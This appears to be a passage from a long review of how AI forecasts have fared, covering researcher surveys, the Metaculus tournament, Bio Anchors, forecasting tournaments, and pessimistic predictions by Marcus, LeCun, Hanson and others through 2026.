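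These 65 forecasts came from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the founders of MIRI, which commissioned the search, belonged to the futurist group. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so searchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

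AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that people who volunteered a date for human-level AI gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who were surveyed. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to publish a prediction than someone who expects it in a century. The public statements are therefore better evidence about the people who made them than about what most AI researchers believed, which limits what we can learn from them about forecasts today.

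## How numerical forecasts made since 2012 have scored

Before 2012, most published forecasts of human-level AI came from people who volunteered a date. Since then, several organisations have asked large groups the same questions and collected their answers as probabilities, so readers can compare what a group expected with what happened. Nobody can score the forecasts of HLMI itself yet, because none of the median dates has arrived. But many of the same people also forecast exam scores, company revenues and other outcomes that are now known.

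### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues repeated the questions about every task and every occupation from two earlier surveys, in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI doing every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider sample in 2023, which covered six publication venues instead of two, doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. The forecast date for AI doing every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey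 in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

These dates are also less exact than they look. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people give a 50% chance by 2035, 2040 and 2100, so the middle answer is 2040. If their probabilities for 2040 are 70%, 50% and 6%, the average is 42%, so the group's date is later than 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgement calls.

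The researchers also gave dates for narrower milestones, many of which have now passed. Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and the 2016 group's forecasts looked very good. Six milestones had come before the group's median date, and six had come after it or were overdue. The group had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. Only one result fell outside its 90% range. The group had been almost sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

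The 2022 group answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine milestones came before its median dates, and the group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey went out, such as a program beating top poker players in 2019, which had a median date of 2027. ChatGPT then met five more within about three months of the survey, though the group had expected them to take between four and ten years. Alexander also notes that no milestone came late, but none could have, because the group's earliest median date was 2024.

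Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. If researchers always say that a moderately hard problem is about six years away, they will be right only once. The evidence partly supports his suspicion. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The success of the 2016 group may therefore owe something to luck.

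The largest error so far is in mathematics. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. In 2022, it was 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, 40 years earlier than the 2016 group expected and 11 years earlier than the 2022 group expected. Forecasts for some easier-sounding tasks were too early. The 2016 group expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could in 2023.

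### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there with cash prizes and 111 questions about AI progress over periods ranging from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

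For each question, the site gave a range of possible values with a probability for each part of it. If such forecasts are sound and each range is divided into ten equally likely parts, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each part. The outcomes of all 69 questions were spread about this evenly, so the forecasts had no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI systems did better on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of new research papers grew more slowly than expected. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, though that could have been chance.

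Prieto was wary of concluding from these results that AI was improving faster than people expected but mattering less, because some of the measures had little to do with AI. The questions about computing power relied on a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

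The forecasts were not very informative either. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0, and about 30% of these forecasts scored below that.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Ajeya Cotra published the Bio Anchors forecast for Open Philanthropy in 2020. In the first of its three steps, she estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several guesses based on biology and weighted them by plausibility. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest, 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of all the computation in the brains of all animals during evolution.

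She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so if new software needs a tenth as many operations to reach the same result, each operation counts as ten. Its growth depends on how much companies spend, how much compute a dollar buys and how efficient the algorithms are. Third, she estimated when the available effective compute would reach the amount required. The median was about 2050.

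*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, compares the growth that Cotra expected with later estimates by Epoch AI. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference becomes enormous:

3.6⁵ ≈ 600

10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000

After five years, developers therefore had more than 200 times the effective compute that the forecast implied. At the expected rate, reaching that level would have taken a little over nine years.

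To see what this does to a date, take GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that needed about 10²³ operations to train, and suppose that human-level AI needs 10³⁵, a trillion times as many. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes almost 22 years to grow by that much and arrives around 2042. At 10.7-fold it takes less than 12 years and arrives around 2032. (Cotra's model was more complicated than this, and its median was later.)

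Most of the error came from Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 3 times. She was close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her efficiency forecast relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered that figure because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but can't measure their progress towards a human-level system in the same way. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching the 2012 winner was an easy task.

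Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist pointed out that this part rested on a single paper about image classifiers. The model still gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as soon as many forecasters now expect. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

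The essay also argues that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that the corrected growth rates point to 2030. These claims are less certain than the error in the growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update*, a forum post, reworks a later model by Tom Davidson that built on Cotra's. Its growth rates differ slightly from the essay's, and changing them from 2.5-fold to 12-fold moves the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to about 2030 depends on a rough guess that the models of 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cuts the compute needed for full automation by a factor of 5,000. Algorithmic progress is also much harder to measure than spending, so even the 3-fold figure is an estimate.

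Bio Anchors assumed much of premise 3 of the optimistic argument, that larger models and steadily better algorithms would supply most of what was missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound and expected some new approach to make it irrelevant. So far, the effect of more compute has been predictable enough for the method to remain useful, and the forecast's main error was predicting too little progress.

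### The Persuasion Tournament

The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on subjects outside their own specialism. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had been settled by mid-2025.

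Four of these questions were about what AI systems could do. Three involved benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

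| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single missed forecast at 9% proves little. The four outcomes were closely related, since faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. Treating them as unrelated would therefore make the chance of all four happening look too small, at about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The four misses are better evidence of one large mistake about language models than of four separate mistakes.

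The same people expected too much of green technology, so the mistake did not reflect general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

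Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended the existing trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Both formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't beat the extended trend.

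The participants also forecast some of the numbers Cotra had needed. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the ranges Epoch AI used. Superforecasters expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year and experts 1.4 to 1.7 times, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5 times. The gap was wider for spending on the largest training runs. Superforecasters expected this spending, which Cotra had foreseen, to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%.

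The next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The people who answered AI Digest's survey expected much faster progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter, and asked them around the end of 2024 what would happen in 2025. Most had some experience in AI but had worked in it for five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

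| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
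| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but OpenAI announced while the survey was open that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score, reached by the end of 2024, already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts. Despite the accurate final median, it is not a good sign that the early forecasts for the year needed correcting within weeks.

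The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some forecasters argued that companies would train their models specifically for this test, and that scores rise quickly once they pass the halfway point. Both arguments were reasonable, but the median forecast of 88% exceeded the 87% of problems that all the models in Epoch AI's own tests had solved between them. The forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some forecasters thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend, and many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

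Revenue came to $30.4 billion, almost twice the forecast, and this error matters most for the view that AI does well only on tests. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. So people who were unusually confident about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it in one year.

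The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They did better on its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting independently, giving 60% and 65% chances of increases, both of which happened.

The accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that AI is roughly on course for HLMI in 2030, the forecasters' median date, though the AI Futures Project suggests that, taken at face value, they do. Forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, so we can't tell from the results which group is right. Some people expect HLMI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. Others expect fast progress on benchmarks but think it means little for most work, and a year of benchmark scores doesn't test that belief.

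### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a standing panel of AI researchers, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel has run only since mid-2025, but events have already overtaken some of its forecasts.

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, and two months after that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

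Panellists who gave low probabilities argued that an olympiad problem can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem requires a deep conceptual breakthrough, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. A different company did it, close to the date he had predicted. Some of the experts' caution came from the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. Some panellists thought this made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became.

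The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models combined.

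The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's eighth set of forecasts in June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, their median dates for it were 2050 and 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. These dates are close to the one in Bio Anchors, so many experts evidently don't share the view that a date around 2050 has become implausible. The question was whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it will exist. The Institute had earlier presented another forecast of this kind as a plain probability, and it corrected the wording after readers noticed, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

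One forecast from the same survey was nearly reached before the survey closed. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at 80% reliability, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, which is the average pace since 2019. On May 8 METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos.

Cotra had made the same kind of mistake in January 2026, when she forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. She extended the trend, added a little in case it had sped up, and arrived at a median of 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published less than two months later, she called this much too conservative and guessed the figure would be more than 100 hours. Her new guess may be impossible to check, because METR has too few tasks that long.

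### Where forecasters still expect too much

Forecasters now underestimate AI more often than they overestimate it, but there are plenty of exceptions. *AI forecasting two years in* reviews forecasts from July 2022 of the best scores on MATH and MMLU a year later. Its author's forecasts were slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. The staff of the AI Futures Project, who expect very rapid progress, did well overall in the AI Digest survey, but three of them made their worst forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. Forecasters have also overestimated public concern about AI and how quickly machines would become able to do some physical tasks.

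Extending a simple trend sometimes gives a roughly correct forecast. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people who extend such trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Metaculus has tested this by entering AI systems against its professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the best AI team was 20 points behind, on a scale where 0 means equal. In the summer of 2026 it was 0.26 points behind, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the forecast has not quite come true, but the period it covers runs to the end of 2027.

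Many recent forecasters expected too little, either because they didn't extrapolate from a long series of measurements or because they did and the trend then sped up. This is nearly the reverse of what the pessimistic argument's first premise describes, which is that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected too much because they extrapolated from a few early successes. The difference is probably due largely to what each group was forecasting. People can extend a benchmark's past scores, but Simon and Newell had no such record.

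Forecasters have also revised their dates for larger milestones, though these changes of opinion don't show whether the forecasts were accurate. In 2022, Cotra moved her median for human-level AI to 2040. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, had over three months moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

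Among forecasts whose dates are still in the future, the only errors we can have found so far are underestimates of progress. If someone predicted in 2016 that AI would prove important theorems in 2066, we can see in 2026 that the date was too late. If someone predicted in 2022 that machines would do every job by 2035, and the true date is 2080, we won't be able to see the mistake for another nine years. Forecasts of HLMI by 2030 can't yet be shown wrong either. Short-term questions, such as those for 2025, don't have this problem. Forecasts on those erred in both directions, though the largest errors about AI's abilities and revenue were underestimates.

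## Predictions that deep learning would stall

Pessimists about deep learning also made forecasts, but mostly in essays, without the dates and probabilities that make a survey easy to score. Some named a task that would stay out of reach, a prediction that fails as soon as a machine does the task. Some expected the boom to end or returns to diminish, though a claim about diminishing returns can't be tested without a measure and a date. Others argued that human-level AI would need a further idea. That claim can't be proved wrong until human-level AI exists, and even then people could disagree about what counts as an idea.

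### Tasks that were supposed to stay out of reach

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had been testing neural networks since the 1990s, listed ten weaknesses of the method. He traced most of them to one cause: networks do well on cases close to their training examples and break down further away. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. They correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), they returned 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had been off in every training example, and the networks had learned to keep it off.

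Marcus concluded that deep learning had "little to offer" on problems of common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He also wrote that no training set would show how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. Current language models can answer all of these questions. They were trained on a large share of everything people have written, including text about bicycles.

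Marcus's reason for the prediction has held up better than the prediction itself. When a model has trained on that much text, few everyday questions are far from its training examples, so it can answer the one about the carrot and still have the weakness he described. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet winner, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because nobody had written anything very close to it.

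Yann LeCun made a similar claim about language models. In a 2022 podcast interview, he argued that no text explained the obvious fact that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, however large it was. Language models were soon answering questions about such situations correctly.

Constantin had a more technical reason for doubt in 2017. A network that has seen 999 mortal men can predict that the next one is probably mortal, but "All men are mortal" is a different kind of statement because it covers every possible man. Constantin regarded neural networks as simplified probability models, and nobody knew how to assign consistent probabilities to statements containing "for all" or "there exists". So nobody knew how to make a network learn them, although Constantin allowed that networks might be an easier special case. The 17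 million lines of the Riemann proof are full of such statements. Constantin's argument did not cover the possibility that a network could write a useful line of logic without calculating the probability that it is true, and that another program could check it.

Mitchell blamed overconfidence about AI on four fallacies: the first-step fallacy, the use of flattering names for programs (which McDermott had criticised), the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, with the body contributing little. Some of her illustrations can be scored as forecasts, though the fallacies themselves are mistakes in reasoning. She wrote in 2021 that the hardest things for machines were those people do without much thought, such as walking down a crowded pavement or carrying on a conversation. ChatGPT, released the following year, showed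 that she was wrong about conversation, but her general point still describes 2026 rather well, since AI can prove famous conjectures while robots struggle with housework.

Carla Zoe Cremer collected the widest set of doubts. In 2019 and early 2020, before GPT-3, she interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to HLMI, which she defined as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Optimists tended to emphasise scale, and pessimists the need for further insights. The experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. One was difficulty forming and parsing grammatical sentences, which is no longer a problem for language models.

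Cremer also identified five areas that both sides cited as support: abstraction, generalisation, causal explanation, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. Models have clearly improved at abstraction and planning, as their proofs and hours-long software tasks show, but without thresholds nobody can say whether they have improved enough. One pessimist told her that deep learning suited well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, which excluded much of what people care about. The pessimist was wrong about labels, because language models learn from unlabelled text, but the point about well-defined tasks would still be a fair summary of Epoch AI's results on its own work.

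### Hanson's bust and the crash of 2026

In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson compared deep learning to a plumbing invention that improves only the very largest pipes, rather than one that makes every kind of pipe cheaper. An invention for large pipes produces spectacular demonstrations, but the total gain is modest because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones. Hanson thought deep learning would be similarly limited because it needed a great deal of data and scarce specialists, while most firms had small prediction problems. He quoted a computer scientist's view that they "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data", meaning a simple statistical method that fits a straight line. He concluded that deep learning could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it was based on such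 hopes.

Hanson said that if he were wrong, he would expect to see huge new revenues from a very wide range of uses, and much higher share prices. A clear break with the history of automation would also require most drivers to lose their jobs, along with the workers in ten other occupations as large.

The leading developers' revenue far exceeded forecasts in 2025. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The job losses have not occurred so far, and Hanson's two decades do not end until 2036.

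His account of the technology was wrong. A small firm can use a language model that another company has trained, without having its own data or specialists. A few developers pay for the training, and the price of an answer has fallen so fast that the method now suits small problems as well as large ones. His economics may have held up better. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth. This is one economist's judgement, but the revenue figures don't contradict it, since they show only that customers pay for AI and not whether they profit from it.

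At a conference in 2019, Hanson also asked the audience to forecast whether DeepMind's staff would shrink by 20% within a year. One listener reported this as Hanson's own prediction. Hanson objected that the organisers had asked each speaker for a topic for the audience to forecast, and that he had chosen one that was relevant to his talk and easy to check. The listener still thought Hanson had implied a chance of at least 50%, but could not recall a clear statement. DeepMind made no such cut, but without a recorded probability, it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast. A cut would also have been weak evidence of a bust, because the co-founder who led DeepMind's applied work was leaving for Google, and the company could have dropped some of that work to concentrate on research.

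A crash did come in late 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 17.9% between October 6 and November 20. Hanson's "soon" can't reasonably mean ten years, so he was still wrong about the date. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in value, which implies it was still worth roughly $2.8 trillion. In the same week, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history.

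Marcus had been warning of a crash since August 2023, and he gives an economic explanation in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). Developers use similar techniques and similar data, so none can keep a lead for long. They compete on price and struggle to make a profit while training costs rise. In *Game over, man* (2026), he adds that Nvidia can't go on selling chips forever to customers who lose money on them, and that it had been financing many of those customers itself. He admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

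This argument about money is serious, and some of the evidence supports it. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank found most of the big American cloud companies spent more cash than they generated this year, so the industry increasingly depends on lenders. But the crash had other causes, including a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, high interest rates and votes against new data centres. Croucher thinks the crash reflects problems with how companies finance AI, not with the technology. If credit stays tight, developers will have less to spend on compute and progress may slow, but that would not mean deep learning itself had reached a limit.

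### Marcus's wall

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who said that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Chollet's claim held up fairly well for image recognition, where most of the drop in error rates had already happened. Marcus's claim covered deep learning as a whole, and he didn't say how anyone would recognise the wall. In March 2022 he went further with an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

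Marcus graded that article himself in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He went through about twenty of its statements, marked none of them wrong, and judged the article "right on the money". Some of this is fair, since models still made stupid errors, as they do now, and nobody had built a household robot like the one in *The Jetsons*. But other statements could hardly have turned out wrong. He had written that scaling laws might not hold forever, which is true of any trend, and that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language, for which he gave no test.

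Marcus also said he would slightly soften the title, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. This is a larger concession than he made it sound, because few optimists would have objected to an article saying that deep learning was improving at some things and not others. Anyone who took the original title literally would have expected little from the next four years, in which models went from making mistakes in arithmetic to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a gold-medal level.

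His later forecasts have deadlines. Marcus (2025) predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025, contradicting Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of the year. Marcus also predicted that no system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

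That is a good record, much better than Musk's. But it doesn't show that progress was slow, because someone who expected AGI in 2028 would also have predicted that it wouldn't arrive in 2025. The writer davegoldblatt did a broader count, covering 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he was most accurate on specific technical criticisms. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims using evidence up to March 2026, before most of the year's advances in mathematics.

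### Whether reasoning models were the missing idea

Constantin thought human-level AI would need a conceptual breakthrough, and others suggested what might be missing. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. LeCun wanted networks to learn from video by predicting the next frame. He was right about the value of prediction, since language models learn in a similar way from text, but he doesn't think text is enough. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises Sutskever's view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field would return to an age of research from 2026.

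Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for a missing idea. They still use the transformer, start by predicting text and learn by gradient descent, but scale alone did not produce them. Constantin counts backpropagation as a major advance and convolutional networks as a minor one. By that standard, reasoning models look like a minor advance, because they changed what networks are trained on, not how networks represent things or adjust their weights. If they lead to human-level AI without a major advance, Constantin will have been right that minor advances were needed but wrong that a breakthrough was.

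Marcus had recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, so he can claim some credit for the Riemann proof, which a language model wrote and a symbolic program checked. He had already cited a similar combination, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in 2024. But he recommended such hybrids because he thought networks were bad at abstract reasoning, and Claude contributed many of the ideas in the proof.

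A good deal of progress came from better data rather than from scale or big ideas. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that better data explained more of the improvement in text prediction than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate synthetic text. This partly supports Hanson's computer scientist, who recommended cleaning the data.

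None of this required anyone to understand a new mechanism in the brain. Those who said larger networks would not be enough were right, at least about the timing, but engineers found the additions by trying things and measuring the results. That counts against the pessimistic reading even if some further idea is still missing.

| Prediction | What would count as failure | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
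| Deep learning has little to offer on common sense (Marcus, 2018) | Networks that routinely answer his sample questions | Failed |
| A model trained only on text will never learn simple physical facts (LeCun, 2022) | Correct answers to questions like his | Failed |
| Conversation is among the hardest things for machines (Mitchell, 2021) | Fluent conversation on most subjects | Failed, though her physical examples held |
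| The boom must soon bust (Hanson, 2016) | Several more years of growth | Failed |
| Deep learning can't remake the economy in two decades (Hanson, 2016) | Eleven occupations the size of driving mostly automated by 2036 | Open |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | He gave no measure | Too vague, and wrong if taken literally |
| The cycle of AI springs and winters is likely to continue (Mitchell, 2021) | She gave no date | Too vague |
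| No AGI in 2025 (Marcus) | AGI by the end of the year | Held |
| Human-level AI needs a conceptual breakthrough (Constantin, 2017) | Human-level AI from small changes to existing methods | Open |

The claims about tasks were the least accurate. Most of the claims that held were predictions that something extreme would not happen within a year. The claims that deep learning is missing an idea have not been refuted, mainly because nobody can test them yet.

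### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

Patel used to be a moderate pessimist. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that developers were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if the developers were close to a machine that learned as people do.

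In November 2026 he changed his forecast. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had not decided that current models learn like people, and he still says that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He changed his mind because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics, and because he thinks AI research is a similar kind of work. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why it does, so AI could find the missing learning method itself.

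Patel supports this with figures from the developers. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much they benefit from it.

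Patel's critics have good objections. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research depends on it less than mathematics does. Cindy Wu argued to him on X that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel's suggested measures include the loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. The loss is easy to measure, but we can't tell from a falling loss which abilities will improve, so Wu's objection still has force.

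In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He thinks forecasts of faster progress depend on a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI research so much that progress explodes even with roughly fixed amounts of compute and real-world data. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence for it insufficient. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

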